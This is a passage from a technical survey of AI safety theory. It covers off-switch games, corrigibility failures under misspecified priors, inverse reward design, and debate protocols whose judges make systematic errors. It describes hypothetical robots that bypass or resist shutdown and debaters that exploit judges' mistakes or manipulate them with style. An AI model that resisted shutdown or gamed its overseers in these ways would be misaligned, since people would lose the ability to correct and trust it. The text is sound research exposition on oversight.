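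The harm depends on the size of the modelling error. If every hypothesis is within $\varepsilon$ of the true $U$, a robot that acts when its average estimate is positive does so only when $U$ is above $-\varepsilon$, so it loses at most $\varepsilon$ compared with the better of acting and stopping. The guarantee about value therefore weakens gradually as the error grows, but the guarantee about deference can fail even when the error is tiny. If the true $U$ is $-0.001$ and every hypothesis gives $+0.001$, the robot stops deferring as soon as asking has any disadvantage. This is harmless for an error of that size, but people want an off switch mainly for large errors.

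### Assumptions about the human

Even with a correct prior, an unreliable human weakens the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who allows the action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, a version of the Boltzmann model from the section on inverse reinforcement learning. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of waiting is

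$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi_H'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $\pi_H'$ is how quickly the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. With $\mu = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the robot defers only if $\sigma$ is above about 1.4. A designer who makes it more confident than it should be can therefore remove its reason to defer. Making it less confident than the evidence warrants has a cost too, since it then earns less for its user. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models irrationality more generally by making the human's utility function random.

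The human can also be perfectly rational but lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that helps someone delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

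| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the person does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the robot instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 1.75, so the best policy sometimes bypasses the off switch.

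Giving the human more information does not always fix this. Garber and colleagues prove that if either player knows everything the other knows, that player can make all the decisions. Between those extremes, giving the human more information, giving the robot less, or letting them exchange a limited number of messages can make the robot defer less.

Avoiding the off switch is good for the person in this game because both players know the payoffs. If legacy code on version 2.0 destroyed needed files, for a payoff of −20, the same policy would average −3. A robot that always waited would score 0, since a person who knew the true payoffs would refuse every time.

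Sven Neth argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that an AI agent might not value learning, and that even one that does might not be certain it will learn people's actual preferences. The first objection is to the step in the proof that treats free information as never harmful. That step holds for an agent that maximises expected value and expects to update by Bayes' rule, but an agent that follows some risk-averse decision rules may turn down free information. The second objection applies to any robot that doubts whether the human's choice tracks $U$, as in the last column of the first table.

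### A sign error in the reward function

The robot's prior over $\theta$ can be correct while its formula for turning $\theta$ into reward is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the risky path at $2 + 52\theta$ instead.

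A robot with the error always takes the risky path, because the path seems to be worth at least 2. When $\theta = 1$, which happens 5% of the time, the person loses 50. The other 95% of cases are worth at most 2, so the average is at most $0.95 \times 2 - 0.05 \times 50 = -0.6$ whatever the person does. Adding a shutdown command halfway along the risky path does not help. The robot knows that $\theta$ is either 0 or 1 and calculates that continuing is good in both cases, so nothing it could infer from the command would change its decision.

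Carey then considers a robot hard-coded to obey the command. The person can now tell it to take the safe path and shut it down if it doesn't, which gives an average of 0.9. The gain disappears if the faulty robot can reach its goal by another route that avoids the place where the command works.

One proposed remedy is *utility indifference*, which compensates the robot for the reward it loses by shutting down. In Carey's simple version, this works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off than passing it, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit.

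Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on as little as possible, ideally one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on an entirely error-free prior and reward function. The robot must also have no incentive to remove or bypass the module. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also builds safety into the design, by specifying a small set of utilities. It proves that these utilities guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game, and its definitions include an explicit test of whether the off switch still works. Such a guarantee depends on implementing the utilities correctly rather than on the prior over human goals.

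### Fully updated deference

A robot that defers because it is uncertain might stop deferring once it has learned enough. The LessWrong article *updated deference* argues that this undermines the whole approach of using uncertainty to make robots defer.

Suppose an AI considers three objectives equally likely and believes that people know which one is right. If it shuts down, people will achieve 60% of what is possible under the true objective. If it acts now on a compromise between the three, it will achieve 40%, so it prefers to shut down. But it may also be able to avoid shutdown, study people until it knows the objective, and then achieve 95%. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in whose model the off switch is the robot's only source of information about $U$, also note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch,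 learn from those sources, and then decide.

The article considers making the AI believe that it cannot learn any more by observation. This conflicts with the AI's reason for deferring, which is that people's behaviour is related to the true objective, so the AI can learn from it. If no possible evidence could resolve the remaining uncertainty, the AI would average over it and behave as if it had a fixed objective. It would also resist changes to its prior, for the same reasons that an AI with a fixed objective resists changes to that objective.

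The article largely accepts that none of this matters if the AI learns the right objective, because people then get what they want. If researchers could specify a prior that reliably led to the right objective, it says, they would have reduced the alignment problem to building an AI with that prior. But it raises the concern that every prior anyone can currently write down probably leads to a different objective.

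The argument therefore depends on realizability. The AI's forecast of 95% can be accurate if the truth is in the prior and the behavioural model is correct. Otherwise, the AI can become certain of the nearest false hypothesis, as the learner in the first section did with the wrong coin. It still expects 95% under that hypothesis, but the result under the true objective could be anything. Carey's robot shows the same problem in a single step.

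Another reply is to use a much larger prior. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scale assistance games to more than $10^{400}$ possible goals by training an assistant to help people build structures in Minecraft. The assistant plans with a neural network that predicts the person's actions and the rewards. It outperformed imitation learning and reinforcement learning without planning, and in a study with human participants it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. But the distribution over goals contains the true one, so the experiment does not test what happens when the true goal is missing. Even a prior over every possible building would leave out a person's wish for the assistant to stop because they enjoy building alone.

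Carey objects to very large priors because exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so any real system would rely on approximations, which can contain errors. A larger prior also does not solve the problem, raised by Armstrong and Mindermann, that behaviour cannot rule out goals opposite to the ones people seem to have.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) rejects the premise that a true $\theta$ exists. It draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, no utility function represents a person's values completely, so no prior over utility functions contains the truth. This is a philosophical argument, not a theorem, and it does not estimate how much value an assistant would lose by using the closest utility function.

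### Checking for missing features

Instead of relying on uncertainty to make a robot defer, designers could build one that always obeys. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives an order at each step and a robot that decides whether to follow it. If the human is not perfectly rational, a robot with a correct model does better by inferring what they want than by always obeying. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

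"Should Robots Be Obedient?" then varied the features in the robot's model. The human's reward was a weighted sum of ten features, and the robot chose among ten actions, estimating the weights by maximum likelihood. When its model had extra features, the robot was more obedient than with the right model and still learned to outperform a robot that always obeyed. When features were missing, it was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than the always-obedient robot.

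Suppose three routes are 1, 2 and 3 km long, and a person orders a robot to take the 2 km route because it is scenic. If the robot models the person's preferences using only length, it can account for a preference for the shortest or longest route, but no weight on length makes the middle one best. It therefore disobeys, however often the person repeats the order. If its model also included scenery, it could account for the order and would follow it.

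This suggests a way to detect missing features. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using maximum likelihood (with a suitable limit on the size of the weights) follows a first order whenever some weights in its class would make that order best. If its features are adequate, it should therefore agree with nearly every order when it considers each one on its own. The check works as follows:

1. The robot obeys every order for the first $B$ rounds.
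2. For each of these orders, it calculates whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its only evidence.
3. If the share of such orders is below $1-\epsilon$, it concludes that features are missing and goes on obeying. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimates.

In simulations with $B = 10$, the check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they were not.

The test can still miss errors. Carey describes a robot that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always chooses the good one, and the robot's predictions are perfect, so it passes the test. It then performs the bad action every time, which means it never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

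### Poor fit as a warning

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that estimates how well its hypotheses explain a person's behaviour. The robot treats a demonstrated path as having probability proportional to $e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi}$, where $\Phi$ contains the path's features and $\theta$ the penalty on each. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance, but this robot infers it along with $\theta$, keeping $\theta$ at length one so that values of $\beta$ are comparable. A high $\beta$ here means a good fit, whereas in the off-switch formula it means a noisy human. If $\beta$ is low for every $\theta$, no hypothesis explains the behaviour.

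In one test, a robot arm learned to carry a cup, with features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When a person demonstrated keeping the cup close to the table, the robot found the right weights with fairly high confidence, even though the movement was imperfect. When the person demonstrated keeping the cup away from their body, which none of the features measured, the robot's belief concentrated on the lowest values of $\beta$ and spread almost evenly over the weights.

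When its confidence is low, the robot can stop and ask. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that in some settings it could ignore the correction and carry on with its task, which is risky if the person was trying to stop something dangerous. A low $\beta$ could mean that the person is clumsy or that the robot is missing a feature, and these call for opposite responses. In the off-switch game, an assistant that attributes a poor fit to human error has *less* reason to defer.

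Bobu and colleagues point out that a robot may explain a person's input fairly well even when the person wants something outside its hypotheses. Larger hypothesis classes make this more likely, so the robot needs more varied input before every hypothesis fits poorly. Their experiments covered only motion planning with a few features.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers sometimes write the reward function themselves and leave something out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. Their behavioural model describes how people choose reward functions. A designer with true weights $w^*$ writes down $\tilde w$ with probability

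$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\; w^*\!\cdot\tilde\phi\big),$$

where $\tilde M$ is the training environment and $\tilde\phi$ contains the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces there. The written reward is therefore informative only about situations that came up in training.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example, a designer trains a robot on dirt and grass, and it later encounters lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot remains uncertain about that weight. If $-10$ and $+10$ are equally likely, their average is zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward may drive through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use the worst of several plausible rewards at each step, which steers the robot away from lava. Their robot entered lava less often than one that took the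 written reward literally, even when it had no separate feature for lava and saw only 50 numerical measurements of each square.

The rule has drawbacks. It makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, and its choices depend on what the designer counts as zero reward.

Inverse reward design moves the realizability assumption from the written reward to the prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say they cannot expect it to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. They give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. Suppose lava's colour is halfway between the colours of the target, worth 1, and dirt, worth 0.1. Every linear reward that is correct for the target and dirt then gives lava a value of 0.55. Since all the plausible rewards put lava above dirt, planning for the worst of them doesn't protect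 the robot from lava.

### Attributes that every hypothesis omits

Omitting something a person cares about from an agent's reward can also cause unlimited harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) study an agent in a world with limited resources, whose reward includes only some of the attributes a person cares about. They give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising *any* such incomplete reward for long enough drives the person's utility arbitrarily low.

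A small example has two attributes that share a budget of 100. The person's utility is $\ln s_1 + \ln s_2$, but the reward mentions only $s_1$:

| $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Person's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.999 | 0.001 | −2.3 |

At first the agent uses spare resources, and the person benefits. Once the budget is used up, it can increase $s_1$ only by taking from $s_2$, and utility falls towards minus infinity. This harm depends on both the shared budget and the shape of the utility function. If the attributes did not compete for resources, ignoring $s_2$ would not reduce it, and if utility were $s_1 + s_2$, moving resources from one to the other would do no harm.

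Uncertainty does not make an assistant defer about $s_2$ when all its hypotheses leave $s_2$ out. It may be unsure how much the person values $s_1$, but if more $s_1$ is better under every hypothesis, it has no reason to ask before taking the last of $s_2$.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better by updating the reward over time. In the example, the person could stop the agent at 50 and 50, or add $s_2$ to the reward once $s_2$ starts to fall. No version of the reward then has to be complete, but the agent has to accept each update. An assistant that is certain of its current reward has no incentive to accept updates, so this remedy needs a source of deference other than the assistant's uncertainty.

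## Do the theorems about debate hold when the judge makes systematic errors?

Assistance games assume that the person can tell a good result from a bad one, but people often can't when the result is a thousand-page proof or a large change to a program. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game for such cases. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner.

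Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point but can assess both. The debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

### How a judge can check more than they can compute

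Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm and assume that both debaters play perfectly. They prove that debate can then answer any question in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponential time.

For example, Alice states how many primes there are below $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this on the half he picked, and after 40 halvings they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality.

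The judge can decide a debate after reading very little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge must inspect. In one of its protocols, Alice writes out every intermediate result of a computation and Bob points to one that he disputes. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed result and its two inputs. For a computation with $s$ elementary steps, the judge reads at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input, the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits in any protocol.

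These theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. An error-free judge matters more as the judge reads less, because the whole answer then depends on a single check.

### What takes the place of realizability

Debate theorems have no reward class that could miss the truth. Three other assumptions do the same work.

The first assumption is that the judge answers small questions correctly. Theorists model the judge as an *oracle*, a black box that answers any question put to it, and define the right answer to the large question as the output of some procedure that uses the oracle's answers. If real judges share a false belief, the theorems still hold, but they guarantee a win for whoever defends the consequences of that belief.

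The second assumption is that the debater defending the truth can find and present an argument for it. The third is that training reaches the equilibrium of the game. Irving and colleagues describe how training could fail. Both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. The first debater to start lying again then wins.

"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment in which two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, a classifier that saw only six of them. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them, so the experiment does not test what happens when the judge gets basic facts wrong.

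### One wrong answer in ten thousand

Suppose Alice supports a claim with two subclaims, each of those with two more, and so on for 20 levels. The claim is true only if everything below it is true. The argument ends in $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ questions that are small enough for the judge to answer. A judge who is wrong on 0.01% of them is wrong on about 105.

A random audit would make this judge look excellent. A sample of 100 questions has a 1% chance of containing an error, and a sample of 1,000 has a 10% chance. But debaters don't pick questions at random. If the claim is true and Bob knows of a true statement that the judge rejects, he can steer the debate to it in 20 moves and win. If the claim is false, Alice can try to build her argument so that the false step is one the judge accepts. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the same concern about AI-written research,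 arguing that optimisation leaves mistakes concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

If neither debater knows where the judge errs, a randomly chosen path reaches an error in 0.01% of debates. The same error rate can therefore affect almost no debates or decide every one, depending on what the debaters know about the judge. Training rewards them for learning where the judge errs.

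The effect of the judge's errors also depends on how the argument is structured. If the debaters take turns choosing the path, each makes ten choices, and the honest debater has to win at all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ questions that the opponent's choices can reach. If the honest debater has only one winning plan, 105 randomly placed errors would defeat it about 10% of the time.

Asking a judge the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer removes most errors that are independent each time. If a judge errs 10% of the time, the majority of 11 independent answers is wrong only 0.03% of the time. Irving and colleagues suggest majority votes as one remedy for judges who believe what they want to hear, but voting makes a wrong verdict more likely when most judges share a misconception. If 60% of people get a question wrong, the majority of 11 people chosen at random is wrong 75% of the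 time, and the majority of 101 is wrong 98% of the time.

For arguments in which every step must hold, the guarantee fails if we measure the judge's error as an average over questions, because a single error is enough to break it, and that error becomes a smaller share of the questions as the argument gets deeper.

### A judge who answers at random

The PSPACE theorem lets debaters do an exponential amount of work, which no real system can. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out her full argument, Bob points to a step, and the judge checks that step. This protocol works only for arguments that people could have checked in full, given enough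 time.

The paper also covers judges whose answers vary. At each step of the argument:

1. Alice states the probability that a judge would answer yes.
2. The two debaters each contribute a random number, and the combination decides whether the answer counts as yes, with the probability Alice stated. Neither can steer the result alone.
3. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks Alice misstated the probability.
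4. If he does, human raters answer that one question many times. Alice loses if their answers differ too much from her forecast.

If Bob never objects, the final step gives the verdict.

The protocol requires the whole procedure to be *$K$-Lipschitz*, meaning that changing the judge's probabilities by at most $\varepsilon$ on every question changes the probability of the final answer by less than $K\varepsilon$. The number of human answers grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the argument. At $K = 1$, the published constants still require about 20 million answers to the disputed question. A better analysis might reduce this, but the protocol has to detect errors of 1/600 in Alice's forecast, and getting even the standard error that low takes about 90,000 answers.

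The Lipschitz condition also gives some protection against systematic error. Suppose the procedure would reach the right answer at least two-thirds of the time with ideal judges, and the real judges' probabilities are off by at most $\varepsilon$ on every question. The real procedure still favours the right answer if $K\varepsilon$ is at most 1/6. With $K = 5$, judges can be off by 3 percentage points on every question. The guarantee amplifies the judges' error by a factor of $K$, so the error must be small on every question. If judges are completely wrong about even one question, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee.

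In this protocol, honesty means accurately forecasting the raters' judgments. In the paper's example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and the debaters have to decide which studies have clear methodological flaws. Alice forecasts that three-quarters of raters will see a flaw in a particular study, and she wins if about three-quarters do. If the raters are mistaken about what counts as a flaw, she has to forecast their mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong on some subset of questions.

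### Obfuscated arguments

Writing out the whole argument takes a lot of work. In a *recursive* debate, Alice only has to break a claim into subclaims, and the debaters expand whichever one Bob disputes. This takes much less work, but it can fail even with a perfect judge.

Suppose $x$ is the product of two large primes and Alice claims that $x$ is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and $x$ into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test that shows $x$ is not prime, so he knows that one of her subclaims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor $x$, and widely used encryption is secure only if nobody can do that quickly. He has to guess, and he almost always guesses wrong. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. The judge makes no error here, but the second assumption fails because Bob is right and cannot produce an argument for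 it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the *prover*, breaks the claim into $q$ subclaims.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, gives probabilities for which of them are true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
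4. They repeat this for $d$ levels. Alice earns a reward whenever she correctly predicts the direction of an inconsistency between Bob's successive estimates.
5. At the last level, the judge's answer replaces Bob's estimate. Rewards grow from level to level, so this one counts most.

If one of $q$ subclaims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can assign each a $1/q$ probability of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate will be off by only $1/q$ and she will earn very little.

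The protocol works for *$\rho$-stable* arguments. At each step of such an argument, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, even if the errors are correlated. If the conclusion needs all $q$ subclaims to be true, $\rho$ is $q$. If it needs only a majority, and two-thirds of the subclaims support it, $\rho$ is about 4.

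*Completeness* means that an honest prover can win. If Alice can answer every subclaim in a stable argument, her expected reward is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ whatever Bob does. *Soundness* means that a dishonest prover can't do as well. For every strategy of Alice's, Bob has a reply that limits her expected reward to

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{Alice's answer is right})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where Bob can make $\eta$ smaller by doing more computation. Soundness does not need stability, so the protocol errs on the side of caution and rejects some true arguments because they are too delicate. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated its main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects this.)

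The other two assumptions become very demanding. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, the equilibrium theorem guarantees that Alice is right on more than 95% of questions only if she has an answerable, stable argument on all but about one question in 25,600 and training gets within 0.00004 of the best possible reward. Bob's work also grows like $2^{3q}$, so $q$ has to be small, which would rule out a majority vote over 99 studies.

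### Sensitivity

A protocol from October 2026 removes some of these limits. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) show that stability is equivalent to *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity already known in complexity theory.

Alice gives an answer to each subclaim. A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims whose answers would, if all of them were reversed, reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a weight $t_i$ so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and keeps the overall total as small as possible:

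$$\rho = \min\Big\{\sum_i t_i \;:\; t_i \ge 0,\;\; \sum_{i\in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every sensitive block } B\Big\}.$$

If this minimum exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

This works because, if Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her false answers would reverse it, so those answers form a sensitive block. The block has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of $\rho$, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least $1/\rho$. Over $d$ levels, he reaches a false answer at the bottom with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. Bob only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false.

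Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do, at least 17 of those answers have to be wrong for the claim to be false. Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so the total, $\rho$, is about 3.9. If she says that only 50 support it, a single error would reverse the conclusion, so $\rho$ is 50 and Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive.

Honesty is now a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, the best choice whatever the opponent does. In prover–estimator debate, Bob's winning reply depends on Alice's behaviour, which makes the equilibrium harder to reach in training. Li and colleagues also prove that Bob and the judge together need on the order of $\rho^d$ questions, if human judgement is a black box and the questions at the bottom are all different.

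The table compares the earlier argument with one where each claim rests on 99 subclaims, which split 66 to 33. Both end in about a million questions for the judge:

| | Every part must be true | Majority of 99, split 66 to 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 20 | 3 |
| Questions for the judge | 1,048,576 | 970,299 |
| $\rho$ at each step | 2 | 3.9 |
| Debates needed to catch a false claim with 95% probability, at most | 3.1 million | 175 |
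| Errors by a judge who is wrong on 0.01% | 105 | 97 |
| Fewest errors that can reverse the conclusion | 1 | 4,913 |

The last row follows because reversing a claim requires reversing at least 17 of its subclaims at each of three levels, so reversing the conclusion of the second argument takes at least $17^3 = 4{,}913$ errors. The judge's 97 errors therefore can't reverse it, even if an adversary chooses where they go.

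The judge's errors can still affect the debate, because the protocol takes the judge's last answer as the truth. A dishonest Bob can pick any subclaims, so he can steer towards one of the 97, where Alice loses if she tells the truth. She can avoid losing by answering as the judge would. Her conclusion is still right, but training teaches her to agree with the judge's mistakes about subclaims.

### Arguments that survive wrong answers

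Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes rules that test for this robustness directly. Irving assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but that we don't know which ones. Bob chooses a rule that singles out at most that fraction, and whenever one of those questions comes up, he can replace the judge's answer with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim survives any such replacement. With $\varepsilon = 0.01\%$, counted over the questions in the table, the second argument survives and the first doesn't.

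The fraction of questions that judges get wrong depends on which questions we count. Judges may be reliable on the questions people normally ask, but not on the strange ones that trained debaters steer towards. If debate makes the questions that judges get wrong 1,000 times as common, a 0.01% error rate becomes 10%. Learned rewards have the same coverage problem. We can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but we still have to assume that judges are right about nearly all of them.

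Someone also has to choose $\varepsilon$. One suggestion in the comments on the post is to estimate it by comparing judges with larger and more expert teams. Another is to raise $\varepsilon$ until debate stops being useful, then lower it slightly. A commenter objects that if a claim depends on only a few judgements, Bob's allowance may cover all of them, and then Alice can't win even if her claim is true.

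Some arguments don't need a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call a computation *$\varepsilon$-robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. A single untrusted AI system performs the computation and commits to a list of the questions it asked and the answers it used. The verifier uses an interactive proof to check that this list, or one very close to it, leads to the claimed output, and asks the judge about a few entries. The number of judge questions is of order $1/\varepsilon$, however long the computation is. This version assumes that the system cannot break standard cryptography. The majority argument in the table is robust to changes in about 0.5% of answers. Ignoring constants, it would need a few hundred judge questions, and the other argument would need about a million.

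Chen and colleagues use robustness to limit what a dishonest prover can do, but it protects against the judge's errors for the same reason. If the judge is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions in the computation, the output is the same as it would be with correct answers. These errors can be systematic and can fall on any of the questions. Robustness replaces an assumption about the judge with an assumption that no small set of answers can overturn the argument. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method of this kind can work for every computation that uses an oracle. They suggest that designers could make tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people, though this would not help with a misconception that everyone shares.

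A judge can also go wrong by stopping too soon. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a judge who updates beliefs correctly on true evidence but stops after $2N$ facts, $N$ from each debater. Debate finds the answer if it depends on at most $N$ facts, but the error can be as large as possible if it depends on $N+1$. For example, if a claim is true only when $N+1$ facts all hold, an honest debater can't show all of them before the judge stops, and a dishonest one leaves them out.

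The error bound is much smaller when some facts matter far more than others. In one version, each fact has at most half the influence of the one before, and the debaters reveal facts one binary digit at a time. The error is then at most $L/2^{\lfloor\sqrt N\rfloor}$, where $L$ limits how much the answer can vary. With $N = 100$, this bound is about 0.1% of $L$.

Kovařík and Carey also suggest swapping the order in which the debaters speak, a test that does not require knowing the answer. If the outcome changes a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. But the test can miss errors. When the facts are independent pieces of evidence, the order makes no difference, but the judge can still reach the wrong conclusion by stopping early.

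### How often real judges are wrong

Recent experiments suggest that judges are wrong far more often than 0.01% of the time, although they test judgements of whole debates instead of the small questions in the theorems. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers:

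| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after hearing one AI argue for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people with weighted votes, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate clearly helped people, but single judges were still wrong 42% of the time when choosing between two answers. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant. No tested method of combining several AI judges significantly improved their accuracy. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The opposite happened in more diverse panels, which gives some support to using juries whose members do not share biases.

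Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether debaters can exploit such biases. The 369 participants read debates about detective stories and chose between the culprit and an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as jargon, padding or fallacies. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers applied the manipulation to both true and false accusations, so the effect came from style and not from the evidence.

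None of the four styles had a significant effect on its own, so the study can't establish which of them worked. The researchers also kept only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt might have less effect. On the other hand, a language model wrote these arguments from instructions, without training against human judges. A debater trained to win would have many chances to learn which errors its judges make.

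Training results so far are mixed on this point. Carro and colleagues cite work in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. They also cite *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which reports the first evidence that debate training can reduce reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

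## Are there guarantees that never assume the truth is in the class?

One response to misspecification is to make the hypothesis class so large that the truth must be in it. The most ambitious version is AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that gives some prior weight to every environment that a computer program can, roughly speaking, approximate. *Embedded Agency* argues that real agents cannot do anything like this, because they are part of the world they are trying to model. A fully detailed model of the world would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself.

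A short program can describe a very large world, so the world's size alone doesn't settle whether the truth is in the agent's class. But the agent also has to compute what each hypothesis predicts. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that the physical world is far more computationally complex than any agent in it.

Another difficulty remains however much computing power the learner has. Suppose a Bayesian learner predicts a sequence of bits, and something in its environment can work out its predictions and always produces the bit that the learner considers less likely. The learner then assigns the first $n$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. If its prior gave the true sequence a probability of one in a million, it would have to assign the first 20 bits a probability of at least one in a million, but $2^{-20}$ is smaller than that. Any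 other positive prior leads to the same contradiction for large enough $n$, so the true sequence must have prior probability zero.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if AIXI's environment contains a second AIXI, that environment is outside the first one's class, so theorems that assume realizability do not apply.

### A guardrail that needs the true theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that blocks an action if any plausible theory of the world gives it too high a probability of causing harm. The guardrail ranks the theories by their posterior probability. A theory counts as plausible if it has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Call the set of plausible theories $I_\alpha$, and let $i^*$ be the true theory, with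 prior probability $P(i^*)$. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid i^*) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid i)$$

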